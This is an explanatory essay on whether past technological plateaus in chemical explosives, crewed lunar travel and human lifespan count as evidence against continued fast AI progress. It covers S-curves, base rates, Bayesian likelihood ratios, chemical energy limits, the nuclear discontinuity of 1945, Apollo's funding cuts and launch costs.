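# Technological plateaus as evidence against fast AI progress: explosives, spaceflight and human lifespan compared

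## The argument and the terms it depends on

A technological plateau is a period of years in which the best achieved value of some measure of a technology stops improving, or nearly does. Several well-known plateaus followed periods of very fast progress. The capabilities of artificial intelligence have risen fast since the late 2010s, and some writers and forecasters treat the older plateaus as a reason to doubt that the rise will go on. Their argument has three steps:

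1. Several technologies improved quickly and then stood still for decades.
2. Nobody can rule out that AI is a technology of the same kind.
3. Anyone who is confident that AI will keep improving fast should therefore be less confident.

The usual examples of plateaus are chemical explosives, crewed travel to the Moon and the maximum human lifespan. Nineteenth-century chemists went from black powder to nitroglycerine and other far more powerful explosives, but the energy in a kilogram of the best explosive has risen little since. Crewed spaceflight went from the first human orbit in 1961 to a Moon landing in 1969, but nobody has landed there since December 1972. Although average life expectancy in rich countries rose by decades during the twentieth century, the longest verified life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

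Other versions of the argument cover more technologies. In *Beyond the Plateau*, Willems (2025) writes that only marginal gains remain in rocket-engine thrust, solar-panel performance, data-centre cooling and transistor density because engineers have already optimised them so heavily. Scientific American reports the economist Robert Gordon's view that the key technologies of modern life, among them electricity, highways, air travel and telecommunications, were all in place by 1970.

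There is little reason to doubt that such stalls happen. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined eleven performance records, from tractor fuel efficiency to bridge span length. It found 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. The group identified flat stretches by eye, without statistical analysis, so the count is rough, but it is good enough for step 1.

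The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. If the Earth had twice its diameter, today's chemical rockets would probably be too weak to put people into orbit. Brooks holds that we are as ignorant now about how hard human-level AI will be, and step 2 relies on this ignorance. But such ignorance doesn't favor either outcome. A person in the 1820s could not have ruled out success or failure, and the rockets did reach the Moon. Nobody can rule out a stall whether its probability is 2% or 70%. To justify lower confidence, a forecaster needs a reason to think a stall is more likely than they had already assumed.

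### Levelling off, and levelling off soon or low

Someone who predicts that AI progress will level off may mean that it will do so some day, within a stated number of years, or below a stated level of capability. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence that progress will level off some day as evidence that it will do so soon or at a low level of capability.

The curve people usually have in mind is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Growth is fastest at the inflection point and slows after it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an epidemic as the standard example. Cases multiply while there are plenty of people left to infect, and new infections dwindle once nearly everyone has had the disease. The essay accepts that no process grows forever, but it disputes the assumption that growth must start to slow at about the time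 someone draws the graph.

Suppose some measure of AI capability is 1 today and would double every year if nothing held it back. With a ceiling K, a simple sigmoid gives its value after t years as K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^−t). The value almost doubles each year while it is small compared with K. Its absolute growth begins to slow when it reaches half of K.

| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 50 |
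|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 48 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 50 |

Suppose someone predicts that the measure will level off within ten years and that it will never reach 100. If the ceiling is 1,000, both predictions are false, because the measure passes 100 during the seventh year and still grows by a third in the eleventh. It does level off eventually, which is consistent with the slogan about exponentials. If the ceiling is 50, both predictions are true. One prediction can also be true without the other. With a ceiling of 50 and a doubling time of ten years, the measure never reaches 100, but after ten years it has only climbed to about 2 and is far from levelling off.

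The argument is hard to settle early because the three curves in the row for year 2 differ by about 6% at most, which is less than the noise in many measurements. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records that a team in a 2022 forecasting tournament made this point in favour of plateaus, arguing that nobody can tell during the exponential phase of a sigmoid where the inflection point will be. That is an equally good reason to distrust a forecast of endless doubling and a forecast that the inflection point is near.

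The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* moves from the claim that exponential growth must end some day to the stronger claim in its title. It starts with bacteria that multiply until they hit the side of the petri dish, and observes that all exponential growth eventually runs into a constraint. The bacteria are a sound example of growth that ends, but a takeoff, meaning a rapid rise to capabilities far above today's, requires only that the limit be high enough.

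Even people who disagree about most other things tend to accept that growth follows an S-curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s, and Theodore Modis, who has spent a career fitting S-curves to historical data. Modis accuses Kurzweil of seeing exponentials where there are S-curves. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the curves take to level off. One of Modis's own forecasts shows that accepting the S-curve still leaves the final level uncertain. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, though he called the figure notional. Use in the United States has since reached about 92%. Adoption was certain to level off, because a share of a population cannot exceed 100%,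 but the estimated level was still about 20 points too low.

Forecasts of AI also show that the level a technology will reach is a separate question from when it will get there. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who were sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI and eleven who were worried about it. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 (the median sceptic gave 90%, the median worried participant 88%). They disagreed about when AI would reach a more demanding level, displacing humans as the main force that determines the future. The median year was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried participants.

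### What to measure and what to compare

Whether a technology has stalled depends on the metric used to measure its progress. For explosives, the metric might be energy per kilogram; for spaceflight, it might be the greatest distance a crew has travelled or the cost of launching a kilogram. One metric can stand still while another improves. Some metrics also plateau because of how they are defined. Scores on an AI test marked out of 100 must level off once models answer nearly every question correctly, whether or not the models' ability is still improving.

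A metric can keep rising after the technology that first raised it reaches its limit. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, with a better type replacing each one that reached its limit, until the record stuck at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Kurzweil's general theory is that every technology levels off but the next one carries the total higher. So showing that large language models, the dominant type of AI system today, must hit a limit does not show that AI capability must.

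A reference class is the set of past cases grouped with a new case to predict it, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Ten of the eleven records in the AI Impacts collection stopped at least once, and the other, particle-accelerator energy, slowed markedly. The base rate for stopping at some point in a record that spans decades is therefore very high, but the relevant base rate for a prediction of fast AI progress over the next five years is that of a stall beginning within those five years, which is far lower.

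Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from base rates, and the inside view when they predict from how the particular case works. For airspeed, an engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of engine, and an economist could have seen that no country had a reason to pay for its successor. For AI, forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, but they don't know why scaling laws hold (the regularities by which more computing power and data yield better models), or whether those laws might fail at some point. The less forecasters trust the inside view of AI, the more their predictions depend on which reference class they choose, and there is no agreed procedure for choosing one.

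### What a past stall is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that relates a belief to new evidence, gives a way to check how much a plateau should count. It is simplest in terms of odds: the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. For a stall in AI the rule reads:

Odds of a stall, given the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if AI is about to stall ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

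The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence does not change the forecast, however striking it is. A past stall is evidence that AI will stall only if stalls of that kind are more likely in a world where AI is about to stall than in one where it is not.

The plateau in explosives can be evidence about AI only through something the two technologies have in common, such as a general tendency of technologies to stall, because explosives stopped improving long before anyone trained a large neural network and AI's future cannot have caused that. Suppose a forecaster considers two accounts of technological history equally likely. On the first, 60% of fast-improving technologies stall within a few decades, and AI has a 30% chance of stalling in the next ten years. On the second, the figures are 30% and 10%. The forecaster's overall chance of an AI stall is then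 20%. If the forecaster picks one past technology at random and finds that it stalled, the first account becomes twice as likely as the second, and the chance of an AI stall rises to a little over 23%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2. These numbers are invented, but a shift this small is typical when the only link between two technologies is a loose general tendency. A specific shared cause could produce a much larger one.

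The example also depends on the technologies being picked at random, but people cite explosives, Moon landings and lifespan because they stalled. Someone who looks for three stalled technologies will find them whichever account of history is right, so the existence of such a list has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice. If they already had Apollo in mind when they settled on 20%, they should not lower their confidence again on hearing about it.

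Arguments about who bears the burden of proof tend to hide all this. Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden on those who expect AI to transform society, who must assume, among other things, that technology will keep growing exponentially. Astral Codex Ten puts the burden on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level, and asks them to either produce a model of AI progress or accept a default such as Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process of unknown workings will last about as long again as it already has. Fisher and Severini also consider the disagreement philosophical, because the assumptions on each side can't be proved scientifically. That is too pessimistic for the narrower question here, because a prediction that names a metric, a level and a date will turn out right or wrong, and people can count past stalls.

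People who cite plateaus as evidence against fast AI progress believe that fast-improving technologies normally stall and that nobody has shown AI to be an exception. Critics believe that each stall had its own causes and that the history of other technologies cannot be used to predict when, or at what level, AI will stop improving.

Which of them is nearer the truth depends first on what caused each stall. AI Impacts lists several candidates: a physical limit, a basic design that engineers have perfected, a change in prices that removes the incentive to improve (cheap fuel makes an efficient tractor less valuable), research effort diverted elsewhere, as in the Second World War, and regulation. The cause also affects how long a stall lasts. Lasers raised the record for artificial light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. The record then stayed flat for 19 years before it began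 to rise again.

The argument also depends on how common stalls are among all technologies that once improved fast, including those that nobody cites because they kept improving, and on whether the causes of those stalls apply to AI. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad gives two reasons to think they do. Easy discoveries come first, leaving harder ones, and AI progress needs many components, such as computation and storage, any one of which could hold back the rest. Fisher and Severini describe the same issue as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, growth accelerates if innovations do, and progress continues at a roughly steady rate if they keep pace with each other.

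## Chemical explosives and the limit set by chemical energy

The plateau in chemical explosives is the easiest of the three to explain, because chemists can calculate the limit behind it. Engineers compare explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive.

According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), early explosives all have factors of around 1 to 3. This range is approximate. Black powder, for centuries the only explosive in use, has a factor of about 0.5, and the best explosive the group found from before 1945 has a factor of about 1.8. Katja Grace (2020), also of AI Impacts, gives a range of about 0.5 to 2 for explosives before nuclear weapons.

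Most of that rise came in one step. Nitroglycerine, first made in 1847, is about three times as effective as black powder by weight. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that the energy released per unit mass of conventional explosive grew by only 20% over the century before 1945. The new explosives of the nineteenth century owed much of their power to speed. Black powder burns at a few hundred metres per second, while a detonation runs through a high explosive at several thousand. Energy per kilogram tripled at most and then barely rose, so by that measure explosives are a weaker example of fast progress than people who cite them tend to assume.

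Progress did not stop completely. Fajardo and Lindsay (2017), in *The quest for greater chemical energy storage in energetic materials*, describe performance as having plateaued, with a gain of about 40% over the previous half century. That figure and the 20% gain for the century before 1945 probably don't measure the same thing, so the larger number is not good evidence that progress sped up. *Comments on TNT Equivalence* notes that the common tests of an explosive against TNT do not all measure the same property. Published results for one widely used military explosive range from 115% to 147% of TNT, depending on the test. That spread is larger than the 20% gain, so small changes in the trend say little about the pace of progress.

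### Where the limit comes from

A chemical explosion breaks some bonds between atoms and forms stronger ones, releasing the difference in energy as heat and expanding gas. Each bond involves only a few electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to individual atoms), and every atom adds weight, which limits the energy a kilogram of material can release. Chemists can get more energy per kilogram by starting with molecules that have weaker bonds, but these molecules also tend to fall apart more easily.

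The extreme case would be a material whose atoms start with no bonds at all. Free hydrogen atoms, the lightest of all atoms, release about 216 megajoules per kilogram when they pair up into ordinary hydrogen gas, roughly 50 times as much as TNT. Nobody knows how to store free hydrogen atoms in bulk. Lindsay, Buszek and colleagues argue in *The Quest for Greater Chemical Energy Storage II* that real materials must stay below even this "free atom limit", because a bond's length and energy are related.

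Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy stored in a range of materials. A selection shows how far apart chemical and nuclear energy lie:

| Material | Energy (megajoules per kilogram) | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 3 | 0.7 |
| TNT | 4.6 | 1 |
| Wood | 16.2 | 3.5 |
| Petrol | 44.4 | 10 |
| Hydrogen | 142 | 31 |
| Uranium, fully fissioned | 80,620,000 | 17.5 million |

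Wood has more energy per kilogram than TNT in the table partly because the table leaves out the weight of the oxygen that wood takes from the air as it burns. If we include the oxygen's weight, hydrogen releases about 13 megajoules per kilogram, only three times as much as TNT. An explosive detonates too quickly to use oxygen from the air, so the figure that includes oxygen is the fairer comparison.

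### Attempts to raise the chemical record

Since the 1950s, US government programmes have studied metallic hydrogen, metastable helium and several other exotic ways to store energy, in search of something better than conventional explosives. Fajardo and Lindsay report that this substantial investment has not produced significant improvements. The National Academies' *Advanced Energetic Materials* describes the target of recent US research as the range of energies between conventional explosives and nuclear fission. Chemistry can reach only the very bottom of that range, which spans a factor of more than ten million.

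Explosives research since 2000 shows the same pattern. Forces News, a British military news outlet, describes a compound that German scientists made in 2011. It was as powerful as theory predicted, but the samples exploded whenever anyone moved or touched them. In 2025 chemists in Germany reported in Nature that they had made hexanitrogen, a molecule of six nitrogen atoms. It holds about twice as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but it lasts only a fraction of a second at room temperature. *Unsaturated Dinitrogen Difluoride under Pressure* (2025) describes a material that exists only in calculations, and its predicted energy of 13.55 kilojoules per gram is still only a little over three times the figure for TNT. These results may raise the record slightly, but they don't change the limit, because all of these materials still get their energy from chemical bonds.

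The limit on chemical energy explains why the best explosives are not much better than TNT, but not why armies fail to use the best ones. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, points out that most American weapons still rely on explosives developed decades ago. US researchers created better ones during the Cold War, but these never reached large-scale production for munitions. Meanwhile, the same weapons gained advanced sensors and guidance. The plateau in explosives in service is therefore longer and flatter than the chemical limit requires.

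### The jump in 1945

Nuclear weapons raised the record for explosives as a whole far above 2. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 4,500 times its own weight in TNT. This slightly understates the change, because the 4.7 tonnes include the casing and everything else in the bomb, while the figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive.

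Even this was a small part of what nuclear energy allows. The complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT (17.5 million in Grace's table, which uses a slightly higher value for TNT). The energy per particle gives the same ratio. TNT releases about 0.04 electronvolts per proton or neutron. The fission of a uranium nucleus, which has 235 protons and neutrons, releases about 200 million electronvolts, or about 850,000 per particle.

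Within 15 years of the first nuclear weapons, bomb designers had achieved much of the improvement still available. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but the best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 the ratio was 5 million. No weapon with published figures has clearly exceeded the 1960 ratio since, so nuclear weapons appear to have reached their own plateau, millions of times higher than that of chemical explosives.

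AI Impacts expresses the jump of 1945 as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group makes such estimates. Its researchers choose a shape for the past trend, usually a straight line or an exponential, and take the average growth between an early data point and the latest one. They then calculate how long the trend would have needed to reach the new value, and subtract the years that actually passed. For explosives they assumed exponential growth, and a rough version of the calculation is short:

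1. Between about the year 800 and 1942, the best factor rose from about 0.5 to 1.8. That is 1.85 doublings in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 620 years.
2. Going from 1.8 to 4,500 takes another 11.3 doublings.
3. At 620 years each, 11.3 doublings take about 7,000 years.

The estimate depends only on its two end points, so the group left out many improvements between 800 and 1942. An exponential also fits the record poorly, because the record was flat for centuries, tripled in a single step and then went nearly flat again. Korzekwa's 20% per century would give about 4,300 years instead of 7,000, and a straight line through the same end points would give about four million years. AI Impacts says only that its alternative assumptions all give more than 3,000 years.

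The exact number of years therefore means little, though the jump was enormous in every version of the estimate. This example also can't show how common such jumps are. AI Impacts searched specifically for technologies that had advanced abruptly, and it warns that its sample is heavily skewed towards them as a result.

### Why the jump was so large

Grace's explanation is that chemical and nuclear energy sources differ enormously in scale, with almost nothing in between. In her table, the least energetic nuclear material is more than 1,000 times as energetic as the most energetic chemical fuel. Even the first working nuclear weapon was therefore likely to be far stronger than any chemical one.

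However, a large physical advantage does not always produce a sudden jump. Grace points to jet-powered cars, which can go much faster than cars with piston engines but passed them only gradually. The cause is uncertain, but Grace suggests that people may introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, before it works well. Grace guesses that nuclear weapons could not start out weak in the same way, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A commenter objected that the United States later built nuclear weapons with yields as low as 10 tons of TNT. This objection is good if the metric is the total size of the explosion, but weaker if it is energy per kilogram, because even those small weapons were hundreds of times as effective as TNT by weight.

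Some writers on AI use nuclear weapons as an analogy for sudden progress, and Grace warns against confusing two events. One is the behaviour of a single pile of uranium, which does almost nothing until it reaches critical mass and then reacts extremely fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compares this to an AI that becomes able to improve itself. The other is the leap in the record for explosives, which came from the switch from chemical to nuclear energy. Chemical explosives also depend on chain reactions, so chain reactions alone can't explain the leap. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

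### Cost tells a different story

On another metric there was no jump in 1945 at all. AI Impacts also estimated what it cost to produce explosive energy equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Year | Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Cheapest conventional explosive compared | $5,600 |
| 1920 | TNT | $10,500 |
| 1946 | Nuclear bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
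| 1946 | Nuclear bomb, including development costs | $111,000 |
| 2013 | Planned US programme of 3,000 nuclear weapons | $400 |

The first nuclear bombs were no cheaper than TNT for the same energy. They were about ten times as expensive if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946. Nuclear weapons later became far cheaper per ton of TNT equivalent, though the estimate in the last row is very rough.

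The evidence for the earlier rows is thin as well. The cost of making one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The conventional prices come from a congressional hearing and cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear figures cover much more. Conventional bombs must therefore have cost more than the table suggests, perhaps enough to close the gap. AI Impacts did not have prices over a longer period, so it could not calculate a jump in years of earlier progress. It concludes only that nuclear weapons were probably not surprisingly cheap.

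Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view of the early costs in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. By his rough estimate, nuclear weapons took about four years to develop and about four more to become substantially better value than conventional explosives. One reader objected that cost per ton leaves out what mattered to military planners, because a single aircraft could now do damage that had previously taken a whole bombing campaign. Others replied that the United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and only slow aircraft to carry them, so the military advantage grew more gradually than the energy figures imply.

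A forecaster in 1940 who predicted steady progress in explosives would have been roughly right about cost per ton but wrong about energy per kilogram by a factor of more than 2,000.

### What a forecaster could have known

Korzekwa's essay started an argument on the web forum LessWrong about whether anyone could have used the record of explosives to predict what came next. Korzekwa had proposed several patterns in the history of technology as a starting point for thinking about AI, including that the first version of a new device is almost always of little practical use. One reader objected that people can find any pattern they like in history if they are free to pick the technology, the period and the metric. Showing that progress was smooth on at least one metric proves very little, the reader argued, because such a metric nearly always exists. The reader also argued that a forecaster in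 the early twentieth century would have learned far more from the measured masses of atoms than from how fast conventional explosives were improving.

Physics supports the reader's point about the size of the jump. When a uranium nucleus splits, the products weigh about 0.09% less than the nucleus did. By E = mc², the missing 0.9 grams per kilogram is equivalent to about 80 million megajoules, which is close to the figure in Grace's table. Nobody could have calculated that number from data on black powder and nitroglycerine alone.

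Before about 1939, a forecaster who knew the relevant physics could have estimated from atomic masses how powerful a nuclear weapon would be, but not whether one would exist in 10 years or 200. Atomic masses don't show whether anyone will find a way to release a nucleus's energy. Physicists discovered fission only in December 1938, and most came to think a bomb was plausible from about 1939.

Korzekwa replied that the patterns were never meant as laws, and that nuclear weapons were an exception with an identifiable cause. Lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over earlier lights as nuclear weapons had over earlier explosives, yet the first laser was barely useful, because researchers could cheaply build a poor one and improve it. The uranium in the first atomic bombs was so expensive that nobody wanted to use it in a weak prototype. This is a reasonable defence of looking at history,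 but much of the objection still holds, because Korzekwa needed to know how bombs and lasers worked, and what they cost to build, to explain why lasers fitted the pattern and nuclear weapons did not.

An engineer in 1940 who understood bond energies could have predicted that no practical chemical explosive would be ten times as powerful as TNT by weight, and that prediction still holds. The same prediction about all bombs would have failed by 1945, because fission bombs don't rely on chemical energy. To use explosives as a precedent for a lasting stall in AI, a forecaster would need to show that today's systems are close to a comparable limit and explain why no other method will get past it.

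## Crewed travel to the Moon and the withdrawal of money

Nine crews travelled to the Moon, so a physical limit can't explain why people stopped going. Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit on 12 April 1961, and six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Apollo 8 took three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, and five more crews landed after them, the last in December 1972. For the next 53 years every crew stayed in low Earth orbit, within about 2,000 kilometres of the ground.

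The record for the greatest distance anyone has travelled from Earth rose very fast and then stopped. The main steps were:

| Year | Flight | Distance from Earth (kilometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Explorer II, a balloon | 22 |
| 1951 | Skyrocket, a rocket plane | 24 |
| 1961 | Vostok 1 (Gagarin) | 327 |
| 1966 | Gemini 11 | 1,370 |
| 1968 | Apollo 8 | 377,000 |
| 1970 | Apollo 13 | 400,171 |
| 2026 | Artemis II | 406,771 |

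The crewed altitude record grew more than a thousandfold in the eight years after Gagarin's flight. AI Impacts, which includes the record among its eleven series, found an earlier 16-year plateau that began in 1935. It dates the next plateau from 1970, when Apollo 13 passed behind the Moon after an explosion on board ruled out a landing.

This series understates the stall because a record can never fall. After the last Apollo flight, nobody could have sent a crew to the Moon at short notice, whereas chemists never lost the ability to make their best explosives. The highest crewed flight between 1973 and 2025, the private Polaris Dawn mission in 2024, reached about 1,400 kilometres, only slightly higher than Gemini 11 in 1966.

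### What Artemis II changed

Artemis is NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts, flew around the Moon and splashed down on 10 April (NASA, 2026). NASA announced on 6 April that the crew had passed Apollo 13's record for distance from Earth that day. The spacecraft neither landed on the Moon nor orbited it (OPB, *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown*, 2026).

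The plateau in distance has therefore ended after almost 56 years, though the new record is only 1.6% higher, and the plateau in landings continues. In February 2026 NASA changed the next flight, Artemis III, to a 2027 test of lunar landers in Earth orbit, and assigned the first landing to Artemis IV in early 2028. An October update in NASA's *Artemis News and Articles* kept the 2028 target. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA had still not chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. If NASA meets its date, the gap between landings will be about 55 years.

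Even the small gain in distance is weak evidence of better technology. Artemis II passed about 6,500 kilometres above the Moon's surface and Apollo 13 about 250, and that difference probably accounts for nearly all of the 6,600 kilometres by which the record rose. A space programme could also improve for decades without raising the record much, because the nearest planets, Venus and Mars, are roughly a hundred times as far away as the Moon even at their closest.

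### Why the journey is expensive

A rocket has to carry its own fuel, and the fuel for the later parts of a trip is cargo during the earlier parts. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the resulting formula in 1903:

Starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(total change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Here e is about 2.718, and the exhaust speed is how fast gas leaves the engine. Because the change in speed is in the exponent, each extra kilometre per second multiplies the rocket's mass instead of adding a fixed amount.

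Chemistry limits the exhaust speed in the same way as it limits explosives. Hydrogen burning in oxygen releases about 13 megajoules per kilogram. If all of that energy went into motion, the gas would leave the engine at about 5.1 kilometres per second, and real hydrogen engines reach about 4.4. At 4.4, the formula gives these approximate masses for a trip to the lunar surface and back:

| Step | Change in speed (km/s) | Total so far (km/s) | Starting mass per kilogram delivered |
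|---|---|---|---|
| Reach low Earth orbit | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8 kg |
| Leave for the Moon | 3.1 | 12.5 | 17 kg |
| Enter lunar orbit | 0.9 | 13.4 | 21 kg |
| Land | 2.0 | 15.4 | 33 kg |
| Return to lunar orbit | 1.9 | 17.3 | 51 kg |
| Leave for Earth | 0.9 | 18.2 | 63 kg |

A round trip to the lunar surface thus needs about seven times the starting mass of a trip to orbit. Apollo needed even more, because the formula ignores the weight of tanks and engines, and some of Apollo's engines used less energetic fuel. Apollo's Saturn V rocket weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch, and the capsule that returned to Earth weighed about 5 tonnes.

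The rocket equation therefore makes a Moon landing very expensive, which can explain why only a government was willing to pay for the trip. But the equation was the same in 1973 as in 1969, so it cannot explain why the trips stopped.

Nuclear rocket engines were also a possible way to loosen the constraint. The United States had tested them on the ground, with exhaust speeds of about 8 kilometres per second. At that speed the last figure in the table would fall from 63 kilograms to about 10, although the engines were suited only to the later parts of a trip. The government cancelled the work in 1973. A reader commenting on Slate Star Codex (2014), the blog that preceded Astral Codex Ten, blamed the cancellation on fear of nuclear power and the collapse of ambitions in space.

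### How the money went away

Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* quotes him asking in April 1961, a month before his speech to Congress, whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets". Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

NASA's share of federal spending rose from 1.2% in 1962 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Percentage Distribution of Outlays by Agency*. It had fallen to 2.3% by 1969, the year of the first landing, and to 1.0% by 1975. The Planetary Society puts it at 0.36% in 2026. Some accounts give a higher peak, such as the 5.3% for 1965 in American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, probably because federal budgets of the time left out Social Security and other trust funds.

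These percentages overstate the cuts because total federal spending grew greatly over the same decades. After inflation, NASA's budget has held fairly steady since the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a 2025 law added about $4 billion to the agency's regular $24.4 billion for 2026. That makes the 2026 budget the largest in nearly three decades (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). Spending on Moon programs is a better measure of the cuts. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo's funding reached about $42 billion a year in today's money, while Artemis has averaged about $6 billion.

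The withdrawal began well before the first landing:

- In 1967 Congress cut $517 million from NASA's request of $5.1 billion. President Johnson, facing a war in Vietnam and a growing deficit, did not oppose the cut, as Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts.
- On 1 August 1968 NASA's head, James Webb, refused to order parts for any Saturn V beyond the 15 already under contract. NASA describes this as essentially shutting down the assembly line.
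- On 4 January 1970 Webb's successor, Thomas Paine, cancelled Apollo 20 because of budget cuts, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*.
- On 2 September 1970 Paine cancelled two more landings and renumbered the rest, so that the programme would end with Apollo 17.

NASA planned ten landings but made six, abandoning one after the explosion on Apollo 13 and cancelling three. The last cancellations saved little. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* records a $50 million reduction for Apollo in September 1970, about 0.2% of the programme's total cost. Fear of an accident may also have contributed, since the crew of Apollo 13 had nearly died that April. But the official reason was money, and NASA said in its budget proposal in 1973 that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more funding.

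Political rivalry has since helped to bring the money back. *Artemis Rewritten* (Chandra, 2026) discusses the revised programme in terms of whether the United States can still beat China to the Moon. Scientific American reports that an executive order in December 2025 made a 2028 landing a priority for NASA. This return of funding is what one would expect if lost demand caused the stall.

A forecaster in 1969 who looked only at the distance record would have seen one of the steepest rises in the history of technology. The budget was a better warning sign, but its peak in 1966 was still compatible with a long, cheaper period of regular flights, because large projects normally spend the most during development. The end of Saturn V production was a much clearer sign, because flights to the Moon could not continue for long without new rockets.

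### Why restarting was slow

When Apollo ended, further missions could have followed quickly, because crews were flying about every six months and two complete Saturn Vs, which later became museum exhibits, were left over. Restarting crewed travel to the Moon has taken decades. President George H. W. Bush announced a return in 1989, but Congress never funded it. President George W. Bush announced another in 2004, and President Obama moved to cancel that programme in 2010, when it was behind schedule and short of money. Artemis began with a presidential directive in December 2017. If its first crew lands in 2028, it will have taken more than ten years to repeat what Apollo did from almost nothing in eight.

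One reason is that people who build a machine keep part of the knowledge of how to build it in their heads. NASA's workforce grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, and most of those people had retired or died before Artemis began. When NASA engineers took apart a surviving Saturn V engine in 2013, they found that its makers had fitted and adjusted many parts by hand in ways not shown in the drawings. Suppliers had closed or moved on to other work, and the special tools were gone.

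Skills can fade even while a programme is running. Artemis I flew without a crew in November 2022, and Artemis II followed more than three years later. Both launches had similar problems with hydrogen and helium. NBC News' *NASA announces major overhaul to its Artemis moon program* reports that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, blamed the long gap, saying that with a launch every three years "your skills atrophy". Payload's *NASA Pushes Crewed Moon Landing to Artemis IV* describes the remedy as a launch every ten months.

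The parts of Artemis that came from a continuing programme fared better. Its rocket uses the RS-25, which flew on the Space Shuttle until 2011, so NASA did not have to design a new main engine. Nobody kept building crewed lunar landers after 1972, and a lander is the main thing NASA still lacks.

Some of the ability to send people to the Moon survived after Apollo, but no one could do it on demand. It is hard to say how much of the delay in returning came from lost skills and how much from thin funding. Dreier expects Artemis to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo in the same dollars. Artemis received roughly level funding for most of its life, whereas Apollo got a large early surge that let engineers work on the hardest problems at once. Artemis is therefore slower but much cheaper, partly because it can use existing launch sites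 and a commercial space industry.

### Launch costs and mass launched

Spaceflight looks very different if the metric is the cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit. The following estimates are rough and in 2025 dollars:

| Rocket | Basis of the estimate | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V (1967–1973) | Whole programme, divided among 15 rockets | $40,000 |
| Space Shuttle (1981–2011) | Whole programme, divided among its flights | $80,000 |
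| Space Shuttle | NASA's figure for an average flight | $24,000 |
| Falcon 9 (since 2010) | Advertised price, with a reusable booster | $4,000 |

The Saturn V figure comes from The Planetary Society's estimate that the rocket cost $80 billion in today's money, and assumes each one could lift about 130 tonnes. The rows don't measure exactly the same thing, because a whole-programme average includes development costs, which a commercial price need not cover. The often-quoted figure of below $3,000 for Falcon 9 comes from dividing the price of a launch that recovers the booster by the larger load the rocket can lift when the booster is discarded. Even on the comparison least favourable to Falcon 9, its cost per kilogram is about a sixth of the Shuttle's.

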